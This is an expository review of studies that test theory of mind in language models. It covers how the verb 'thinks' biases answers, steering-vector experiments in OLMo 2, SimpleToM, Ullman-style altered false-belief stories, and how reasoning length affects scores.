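"Think" is a non-factive verb, meaning it does not imply that what follows is true. The library may be closed if Priya thinks it is open, but not if she knows it is open. A speaker who is sure that the library is open, and that Priya has good reason to believe so, would normally say "knows", so a listener who hears "thinks" may infer that the speaker is unsure or believes Priya is mistaken. Linguists call this weak suggestion an anti-presupposition. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding "and she's right".

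In Sean's story, the reader knows that the book is now in the basket. If Sean watched Anna put it there, we would normally say that he knows it is in the basket. "Sean thinks the book is in the" therefore suggests that he is mistaken and that the next word is "box". This answer is wrong in the true-belief version, where Sean saw the move, but it is reasonable to read "thinks" this way, and the human results suggest that people do so too.

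A language model could learn from ordinary text to treat "thinks" as a sign of a false belief, if writers tend to use the word for beliefs that are doubtful or wrong. Trott and colleagues suggest that this habit is easier to learn than false-belief reasoning because it is tied to a particular word. To answer correctly in all versions of Sean's story, a reader may instead need to form a picture of the situation and of what each person in it has seen.

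Models might also have learned to associate "thinks" with published false-belief stories, which often use the word and usually call for the place where the object started as the answer. Replacing "thinks" with "knows" would help to separate the two explanations. If the anti-presupposition is responsible, "Sean knows the book is in the" should push models towards the basket, since "knows" implies that Sean is right. If models associate any mental-state verb with these stories, "knows" might push them towards the box. Neither of the studies that used these passages on open-weight models included this comparison. The two probes also differ in other ways, since one describes a belief and ends in "in the", while the other describes an action and ends in "from the".

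### The crossover between true and false belief

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that "thinks" made models more accurate on false belief and less accurate on true belief. Their statistical model estimates that replacing "thinks" with an action verb changes the log odds of a correct answer by −1.11 for false-belief passages, and that this change is 2.07 higher for true-belief passages. On the usual reading of such figures, the replacement cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third on false belief and multiplies them by about 2.6 on true belief. The researchers describe the implicit probe, which uses the action verb, as harder in general, but by these estimates it is harder only on false belief.

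Larger models were also more accurate on false belief but less accurate on true belief. A researcher who tested only false belief would conclude that theory of mind improves steadily with size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should get credit for theory of mind only if it does well regardless of the condition.

The crossover was strong in base models and somewhat weaker in instruction-tuned ones, mainly because instruction tuning made models more accurate on false belief with the implicit probe. It was stronger in reasoning models than in base models. The researchers scored the word that came straight after the passage, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning first. This may be why reasoning training looks harmful here but helpful in some other tests. Even in other tests, the benefit is inconsistent. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026)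 reports that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without reasoning training.

### OLMo 2 with and without the word

Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked most closely at OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data. They searched the data and concluded that it did not include the test passages, though it probably included stories of the same general form. The table shows the share of correct answers at the end of pre-training, before any training on instructions. Each belief score covers 48 passages, and the last column averages the two belief scores.

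| Parameters | Probe | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "thinks" | .292 | .750 | .521 |
| 1 billion | action verb | .250 | .771 | .510 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | .562 | .688 | .625 |
| 7 billion | action verb | .042 | 1.000 | .521 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | .938 | .188 | .563 |
| 13 billion | action verb | .542 | .896 | .719 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | .979 | .354 | .667 |
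| 32 billion | action verb | .833 | .750 | .792 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was right on 45 of the 48 false-belief passages but only 9 of the 48 true-belief ones. It named the starting location 94 per cent of the time when the character had missed the move and 81 per cent when the character had watched it, a difference of only 13 points. With the action verb, it named the starting location 54 per cent of the time after a missed move and 10 per cent after a watched one, a difference of 44 points. Its average accuracy was therefore higher with the action verb (.72) than with "thinks" (.56).

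The true-belief scores show that much of the model's success on false-belief questions with "thinks" came from a tendency to choose the starting location. Someone who ran only a false-belief test might well conclude that the model needed "thinks" to reason about beliefs, because its accuracy fell from .938 to .542 without the word.

The average for the 32-billion model also rose without "thinks", from .67 to .79, but possibly for a different reason. With "thinks", its odds of naming the starting location were about 26 times as high when the character had missed the move as when the character had seen it, compared with 15 times as high with the action verb. The word seems to have pushed all of this model's answers towards the starting location without making it any worse at telling the two situations apart. For the 13-billion model, the same ratio was about 10 with the action verb and only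 3.5 with "thinks", so the word did make that model worse at telling them apart. The figure of 26 depends on a single error in 48 passages and could easily have been much lower.

The 7-billion model shows the reverse pattern. With the action verb it named the object's current location almost every time, so it scored perfectly on true belief but gave only 2 correct answers out of 48 on false belief. "Thinks" made it name the starting location more often, which raised its average score from .52 to about .63. The same shift lowers the score of a model that doesn't already favour the current location so heavily. The 1-billion model stayed close to chance with both probes.

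In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, stating the character's attitude improved false-belief scores at every model size, although by very little in the smallest model. At one point, however, they write that it hurts false-belief reasoning.

The exact scores also deserve some caution. Averaged over both probes, the 13-billion model scored 64 per cent here, whereas Trott and colleagues report 74.5 per cent for the 13-billion base model on the same passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested it at an earlier stage of training and corrected for the chance that a predicted word was only the beginning of a longer one, and either difference might have affected the score.

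The researchers also traced how these patterns developed by testing saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in pre-training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80 per cent on a test of English grammar within the first 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the belief passages. Accuracy on true and false belief diverged during the same phase of training. The models had so far learned only to predict text, so the bias does not depend on instruction tuning or on the preferences of human raters. Later training did affect the bias, making the smaller models somewhat more accurate on false belief and the 32-billion-parameter model considerably less accurate on true belief.

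### Adding and subtracting a "think vector"

To test whether the information that "thinks" carries actually causes these answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the model's internal state directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and worked as follows:

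1. They paired passages that were identical except for the probe, so that one ended with "thinks" and the other with an action verb.
2. They ran both passages through the model and recorded the vector for the last token at each layer from 8 to 16.
3. They subtracted the vector for the action verb from the vector for "thinks". What remained was the internal difference that the wording made, which they called the think vector.
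4. For each of the twelve stories, they built this vector from the other eleven, so that it could not carry information about the story they were about to test.
5. They ran the test passages again and either added the think vector at one of these layers or subtracted it, then compared the model's accuracy with its normal accuracy.

If the vector has the same effect as the word, adding it should shift answers towards the starting location and subtracting it should shift them away. The effects were clearest at layers 10 to 12.

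| Passage | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | more accurate | less accurate |
| False belief, "thinks" | less accurate | less accurate |
| True belief, action verb | less accurate | more accurate |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | more accurate |

The only result that does not fit came from adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks". This should have helped or changed nothing, but it made the model less accurate. The researchers note that accuracy on these passages was already near its maximum, and suggest that adding a redundant vector may disrupt the model.

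This is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores because the passage stays the same while the researchers change the model's internal state. It shows that the difference between the two probes can by itself change the answers. Calling it a "think" vector goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because the vector contains every difference between the two endings, including "in the" versus "from the". It may also contain a plain preference for the starting location, which would produce nearly the same results whether or not the model represented anyone's beliefs. The researchers chose this model because the probes affected it so strongly, so the vector may have less effect in others. Other researchers have located small sets of parameters that seem to specialise in false-belief questions, but that work addresses how models track beliefs rather than the effect of this verb.

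### Asking what people know and what they will do

The two probes are also different tasks. After "Sean thinks", the model has to report his belief, while after "Sean goes to get", it has to predict what he will do because of that belief. In an earlier and much larger test, from 2024, models were far better at reporting what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used two-sentence stories in which a character does not know something important. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers left out words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes", so the reader has to realise that nobody can see through the can. Each story comes with three questions:

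- *Mental state.* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- *Behaviour.* Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- *Judgment.* She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 in which three human annotators found no fault. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the paper's 21 models; the researchers later added models from 2025. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

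| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Scores far below 50 are more informative than scores near it, because a model that was guessing would not be wrong 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o usually judged Mary's purchase unreasonable, which it would be if she knew about the mould. The model seems to have judged her by the facts in the story instead of by what she knew. The last three models in the table, all reasoning models, did better on judgment, but GPT-5, the newest, still scored below chance. Gu and colleagues also gave 50 of the stories to people, whose accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

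Asking a model to reason aloud did not reliably solve the problem. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. Told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that offering to help would put the neighbour at risk of a bite, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, although nothing in the story suggests that the neighbour knows about the snake. GPT-4o answered 62.8 per cent of the behaviour questions correctly with this general instruction, and 87.4 per cent when the instruction also told it to think about what each person was or was not aware of.

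The researchers also reminded the models of the mental-state question and their own answer to it by including both in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent on behaviour and from 15.3 to 42.2 per cent on judgment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 96.9 and 84.1 per cent. With both the reminder and the instruction to consider awareness, the three models tested averaged between 94 and 97 per cent over the three types of question. Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what a character knows but often fail to use it unless prompted.

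The crossover also suggests another possible reading. In every SimpleToM story the character is unaware, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no". A model that assumes ignorance by default could answer every one correctly without understanding that people can't see into an opaque can. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, answered 91.8 per cent of these questions correctly, while the 3B version answered 62.1 per cent correctly. A default "no" would explain this gap better than the smaller model having a better grasp of what people can see.

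The reminder may help a model use an inference it has already made, or it may just push the model towards treating the character as ignorant, much as "thinks" pushes it towards a false belief. Either effect would raise accuracy when every character is in fact ignorant. Gu and colleagues defend leaving out true-belief stories by arguing that such stories cannot show whether an answer came from the character's belief or from the facts. That is correct for a true-belief story by itself, but if the researchers paired each story with one in which Mary opens the can first, a model that always assumed ignorance would get half the stories wrong.

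*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on SimpleToM and three other sets of questions. On SimpleToM, all three models answered questions about mental states more accurately than questions about behaviour. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 99.4 per cent of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Combining the reminder with brief training of a few added parameters on an answered question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7 per cent.

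These gains show that the ordinary score understates what the model can achieve with help. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the gains do not show the model already had all the knowledge it needed, because the answered questions may themselves supply relevant facts. When the researchers put an answered question in the prompt instead of training on it, accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0 per cent, but accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

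The size of the gap depends on the method and the test. Gu and colleagues reported 54.6 per cent on judgment for Llama 3.1 8B, about twice the later figure, perhaps because the two teams scored answers differently. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories about several characters, the three models in Saxena and colleagues' study were at most 8.5 points better at identifying attitudes than at answering questions that required further reasoning about beliefs. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over several scenes, one of the three did better on questions about the changes than on those about the states themselves.

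DynToM also shows that a cue may not be enough for a model to answer correctly. Saxena and colleagues gave three models tables of the characters' mental states, so the models no longer had to infer them. Even so, overall accuracy was 42.2 per cent for the best model and 14.5 per cent for the worst, on questions with seven or eight possible answers.

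## Changing one decisive detail in a familiar story

Some tests change a fact in the story, unlike those that delete supporting text or replace "thinks" with an action verb in the question. They keep the usual characters, containers and questions, but add one detail that reverses the right answer. In the usual version, Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box while John is at school, so John will look in the basket when he comes back. If both containers are transparent, John can see the cat when he comes in, so he will go to the box.

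Researchers call a small change to a test a perturbation. This one should cause little trouble for a reader who works out what John can see, but a reader who has only learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place will still say "basket". Models may well have learned this pattern from the tests themselves, because Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published ones.

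Models from 2023 failed most of these altered stories. Later models that reason before they answer pass most of them, and the stories they still fail may not have a single right answer.

### Eight altered stories

The best-known alterations come from *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, by the psychologist Tomer Ullman (February 2023). Ullman started from two of Kosinski's stories, one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and one about a cat that Mark moves. GPT-3.5 had given the expected answers to both, with probabilities of 99 per cent for "chocolate" and 98 per cent for "basket". Ullman then made four changes to each story and measured the probabilities again.

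The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the original answer, which the changed detail had made wrong. The first column of figures is for a direct question about belief. The second is for a question whose answer depends on that belief, either what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

| Change to the story | Answer that is now wrong | Belief question | Dependent question |
|---|---|---|---|
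| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Both containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
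| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 gave the right answer the higher probability only once. In the story where Sam finds the transparent bag, it gave "popcorn" a 58 per cent probability as what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported this as a failure too, but then discovered an accidental double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" the more likely answer at 53 per cent. If a stray space can reverse an answer, the individual percentages are only a rough guide.

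The last change is the simplest because it adds no new objects or events to interpret. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 predicted with near certainty that he would think it was in the basket. Ullman suggests that a model that always predicts people will look where the object isn't would give the same answer for both men.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that gives the right product for a hundred pairs of small numbers but fails completely on 213 × 261 has evidently not learned to multiply. The analogy works if the altered stories require the same reasoning as the originals, but they also require other knowledge, such as that people can see through clear plastic and usually look around when they enter a room. A model without this knowledge could fail the altered stories even if it reasoned well about beliefs.

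Ullman did not offer a larger set of variants, partly because a model could train on them and then pass, which would leave unclear what it had learned. In Ullman's view, even a model that passed every variant might not have theory of mind, because people judge minds by both behaviour and what produced it. For example, nobody feels obliged to reply to "have a nice day" when it is a recording triggered by a motion detector. A test could therefore be valid for children but prove little about a language model, which has been trained on far more text than any child encounters.

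### Newer models that did worse

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) systematically applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models were using similar shortcuts.

GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly on the original unexpected-transfer stories. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them. On unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the label and the real contents.

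An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had done better than GPT-4 on several of the altered transfer stories.

| Change to the story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

The older model is unlikely to have understood transparency better. In all three altered stories, the right answer is the object's current location. A model that often gives this answer regardless of what anyone has seen will do well on them and badly on the originals. Shapira and colleagues report that newer models were better at the original false-belief stories. These models seem to have shifted from defaulting to the current location towards defaulting to the starting location, much as the word "thinks" shifts answers towards the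 starting location.

The categories were also small. A score of 18.8 per cent, for instance, would match three right answers out of 16. Even so, scores of zero on two separate alterations are hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. People seldom write down what is obvious, and a story about a character who correctly believes what is in front of them is dull, so a model trained on human writing may favour a surprising continuation. Instruction tuning may also lead a model to treat every detail as relevant, so that a label mentioned in the story affects its answer even when the character can't read.

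### Stating the missing step

Neither explanation shows where in the story a model goes wrong. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out by stating the steps of the argument one at a time. SCALPEL stands for Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae. If a model fails because it misses a step, stating that step should fix the error.

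Pi and colleagues applied the method to the transparent-container version of the unexpected-contents task. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. To reach "ice cream", a reader needs roughly these steps:

1. People can see into a transparent container.
2. Anna looks at the container when she reads its label.
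3. When she looks, she recognises what is inside.
4. She therefore believes that it holds ice cream, whatever the label says.

The researchers sampled 20 answers from each model for every version of 14 items. They swapped the contents and the label to control for any fixed preference for one food. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A transparent container | 22.1 | 20.4 |
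| A see-through container | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| A transparent container that anyone can see inside | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She looks carefully, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |

Explaining transparency did not help, so a poor grasp of the word did not cause the wrong answers, although a model might still have had one. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but both models remained below 50 per cent. The order of looking and reading made little difference, which is evidence against the models simply following whichever item the story mentioned last.

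The largest gain came from stating that Anna recognised what was inside. This corrected most of GPT-4's failures, and the model solved 11 of the 14 items by a measure similar to Kosinski's. GPT-3.5 rose only slightly above chance, so it must have had other difficulties as well.

An added sentence that states a step also lengthens the story and can draw attention to the character's mind, so Pi and colleagues ran two further versions on GPT-4. Accuracy was 27.1 per cent when Anna looked at the container and recognised "what it says", and 55.7 per cent when she visualised what was inside. The researchers conclude that neither length nor the mention of a mental state fully explains the effect of "recognises what is inside".

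These controls are useful, but their wording could also affect the model's answers. "What it says" brings the label back into the story just before the question, which may explain why GPT-4 did worse with it than when Anna only looked. The visualising version accounts for about half of the total gain and shares the words "what is inside" with the successful version, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning the contents again. "Recognise", like "know", also implies that Anna is right, and a model could respond to this implication without linking it to what she saw.

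Pi and colleagues infer that the models do more than match patterns, because the repaired stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the unrepaired ones were. This is good evidence that the models don't merely recognise the whole story and repeat its usual ending, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on narrower rules, such as answering with the real contents when a nearby sentence refers to them.

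The method was meant to separate trouble with beliefs from trouble with common sense, but knowing that people recognise what they look at is both common sense and part of working out what somebody knows. Pi and colleagues accept that such inferences are "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind". Once the story states that Anna recognises the contents, little is left to infer about what she believes. GPT-4 scored 90 per cent with that statement, which shows that it could use it to override the label, but its score of 20 per cent without the statement shows that it usually did not infer Anna's recognition itself.

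GPT-4o, a later model, lost little accuracy when Babarczy and colleagues deleted statements of this kind from the Strange Stories. The plots of those stories still lead to the expected answer, however, whereas the familiar plot of an altered story leads away from it, so a model that misses a step can't rely on the plot instead.

### How people answer the altered stories

Ullman's argument depends on these changes being trivial for anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues checked this by giving altered stories of the same kind to 757 people. The GPT models again did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

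The stories themselves suggest some possible reasons. In the phone-call story, John believes Mark's message about moving the cat, yet the last sentence states that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. The story about Mark ends by stating that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which a quick reader could take to include the move Mark made himself. When Sam can neither see into the bag nor read, she has no reason to believe it holds chocolate or popcorn.

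Other failures are harder to excuse this way. Ullman reports that GPT-3.5 still gave the wrong answer about the transparent containers when the story added that John looked carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

The human results undermine Shapira and colleagues' argument that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that rule, many ordinary adults would not have it either. Pi and colleagues note that a failure may come from the extra demands of an altered story rather than an inability to reason about minds. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency. Adding the missing steps one at a time for human readers, as Pi and colleagues did for the models, would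 help to answer this.

### Models that reason before they answer

By 2026 the altered stories had been public for three years, and new models might have been trained on them. Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn therefore wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude. They ran Claude with and without written reasoning (its "thinking" mode).

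The models first answered questions about the seven types of Strange Story that van Duijn and colleagues used in 2023. GPT-5 averaged a perfect 1.00 across the seven types, R1 and Grok 3 mini .98, and Claude .95 whether or not it reasoned first. The few errors were reasonable. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess.

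The new altered items were harder. De Haan and colleagues report scores for 14 questions, two about each of seven short stories. An answer earned full marks if both the result and the reasoning were correct, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model later changed its answer. The table gives the average score for each story, with the overall average in the last row.

| Change to the story | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
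|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A see-through box has a false label | 1.00 | .50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .75 |
| The character cannot read | 1.00 | .75 | .50 | .75 | 1.00 |
| A friend has told him what the box holds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .75 | 1.00 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 1.00 | .50 | .75 | 1.00 | .75 |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | .50 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
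| A phone call tells him about the move | 1.00 | .75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | .71 | .50 | .68 | .64 | .64 |

These averages combine near-perfect scores on five stories with near-total failure on two. Without those two stories, Claude with thinking would score 1.00, R1 and Grok 3 mini .90, GPT-5 .85, and Claude without thinking .70. All the models do far better on the false-label stories than GPT-3.5 did on Ullman's versions, although the stories and the scoring differ.

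The most direct evidence that written reasoning helps comes from comparing Claude with and without thinking. Claude earned full marks on ten of the 14 questions with thinking and on four without it. Thinking improved its answers to six questions and worsened none. But those six questions come from only four stories, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. There was no such benefit on the Strange Stories. De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more when a story is designed to mislead the model.

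An error Claude made without its thinking mode shows how thinking may help. In the story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". When the researchers asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude answered Nike shoes, saying that the label would override his memory. When they asked "Why?", Claude reversed itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys in the box. Claude had given its first answer before working through the story, whereas in thinking mode it works through the story before answering.

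De Haan and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that the model already had the necessary ability but failed to use it reliably. They also draw on earlier research which found that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already reach, without adding new ones. But the reversal alone is weak evidence. Claude's second answer began "You're right to question this!", so it may have treated the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Asking the same follow-up after a correct answer would show how often a challenge alone makes the model switch. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude without thinking is not a base model.

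Some of the lost marks are due more to flawed questions than to the models' reasoning. In one story, Jake, who cannot read, comes to a road sign, and the model must predict which way he will turn his car. GPT-5 scored zero on this question, but the story gives no basis for predicting a direction. Another question includes the statement that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box, which the model must judge true or false. R1 worked out that Jake knew the box held toys and should not be delighted, but it treated the statement that he was delighted as part of the story.

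### The flower on the suitcase

In the story that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu then returns to the room, and the story ends with the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The researchers asked the models where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. They expected "on the suitcase" because a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view.

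In its reasoning summary, Claude listed the events in order and correctly placed the flower on the suitcase. It then noted that Adu had not seen the move, called the problem "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. Claude had not misread "on" as "in", but it did not work out from the flower's position what Adu could see. Pi and colleagues had to supply the same kind of step for GPT-4.

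The phrase suggests that Claude recognised the type of story and then applied the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer another. They argue that the changes seem trivial to people because people picture the scene, while a model that works through language has to derive what is visible in several steps. They also note that recognising a famous test would not explain the models' progress on other kinds of task. We cannot tell from the summary which account is right, since what a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

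The see-through shoe box complicates the explanation about picturing. It too depends on what someone can see, yet three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it, and Grok 3 mini got three-quarters. However, the shoe-box story states that "you can see what is inside", while the flower stories leave the reader to infer this. The shoe-box story also looks less like the Sally–Anne test, because nothing is moved while someone is away. Either difference could account for the better scores, even if no model pictures anything.

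It is also doubtful that "on the suitcase" is the only right answer. In Ullman's version of this story, John looks around the room, but the new version leaves this out. Adu has only just come in, and until he looks around, he will still think the flower is on the chest. The closing sentence about his ignorance encourages this reading, as does the question of where he "will look for" the flower, which suggests he has not seen it yet. The story with transparent containers, in which Lin moves a flower from a bag of water to an aquarium, has the same problem.

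The four questions about these two stories account for most of the difference between a near-perfect score and one of about .7. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so we don't know whether people would score above zero or mostly give the same answers as the model. Given how Strachan and colleagues' participants did on Ullman's variants, a human score well short of perfect would not be surprising. A fairer test would have Adu look around and plainly see the flower, because a model that still answered "on the chest" would clearly be following the familiar story.

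Stronger models than GPT-5 and the others in this experiment are now available, and they may do better on these two stories as well. Higher scores would be hard to interpret, because the wording is unclear and a model could improve by guessing which answer the researchers wanted.

### Longer reasoning and false-belief answers

Claude improved with thinking, but more reasoning can also lower a model's score. Nanxu Gong and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, using HiToM, a set of stories with deceptive characters and up to four levels of nested belief. OpenAI's o3 scored .838 at its lowest reasoning effort and .693 at its highest. On two easier benchmarks, effort made almost no difference.

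Limiting the reasoning also helped some open-weight models. Qwen3-8B scored .481 on HiToM with unlimited reasoning and .558 with its reasoning mode off. It scored .706 when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in reasoning tasks generally, where accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning to a peak and then falls.

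The effect in Gong and colleagues' study may have been exaggerated by a cap of 2,048 tokens per response, which they applied wherever they could. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap would cut off a response at about 8,000 characters. DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM had a large peak between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, and many of them may have been unfinished responses rather than wrong conclusions. If so, any method that shortened the reasoning would raise the score by leaving room for an answer. Harder questions also tend to have both longer responses and more errors.

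Answer format may also affect results on the altered stories. When Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM, R1's score rose from .549 to .691 and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from .481 to .629. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from .557 to .510. The researchers argue that the options led reasoning models to try to justify each one instead of following the story. Shapira and colleagues and Pi and colleagues both offered a choice of answers, while de Haan and colleagues mostly asked models to complete a sentence or judge a statement, so the format may explain some of the difference between their results.

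Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" swayed reasoning models more than base models. This seems to conflict with Claude's improvement, but the reasoning models in their study apparently had no chance to reason before answering. That may not fully explain the conflict, because some models that do reason first also lean towards false-belief answers. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories based on the Sally–Anne test. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three OpenAI models, two of them at different levels of reasoning effort.

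| Model | Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no reasoning mode | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini | medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini | high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1 | low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1 | medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 |
| o1 | high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

As o3-mini reasoned more, its score rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent on false-belief tests and fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent on true-belief tests. Its average score did not change, so the model had mostly become more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

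With o1, more reasoning effort improved accuracy on true-belief questions and reduced it very little on false-belief questions. De Haan and colleagues cite this as evidence that effort does not always harm true-belief performance. Even at high effort, however, o1 got only about half of the true-belief questions right, compared with 80.5 per cent for GPT-4o. In most of the altered stories, the character knows the truth, as in a true-belief question, so a model with o3-mini's tendency could do worse on them the longer it reasoned.

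## The same mental-state problem in an unfamiliar or bare setting

Deleting cues from a story leaves its plot intact, so the altered story still resembles the original test and a model may answer from memory. Abstract transfer is a stricter test, in which a model has to give the same answers to a logically equivalent problem set in a different or barer situation. If researchers move the problem to a film festival, for example, the answer has to follow from the relation between belief, desire, effort and action. Whatever the story is about, people generally choose the option that they believe will give them most of what they want, after allowing for the effort of getting it.

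Failures are harder to interpret, though, because a new setting introduces new facts, so two problems that look equivalent may not be. This difficulty applies to the best-known result of this kind, in which GPT-4o's answers in one setting only loosely matched its answers in another. Newer reasoning models perform well across many changes of setting, and one of them is better than people at planning how to lead someone else to a particular belief.

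### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, built two small worlds with the same logic. In ContainerWorld, a character stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and likes either both fruits or only one. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible desires and nine combinations of actual contents make 243 situations. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container the character would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

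In MovieWorld, the character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both last two hours, so the character can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and the character has beliefs about the genres and likes at least one of them. Every situation in ContainerWorld has a counterpart here.

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
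|---|---|---|
| Likes | apples, not oranges | action, not romance |
| Believes the easy option is | oranges (box) | romance (in 5 minutes) |
| Believes the costly option is | apples (basket) | action (in 90 minutes) |
| Extra cost | a walk of 50 steps | a wait of 85 minutes |
| Expected choice | basket | the later film |

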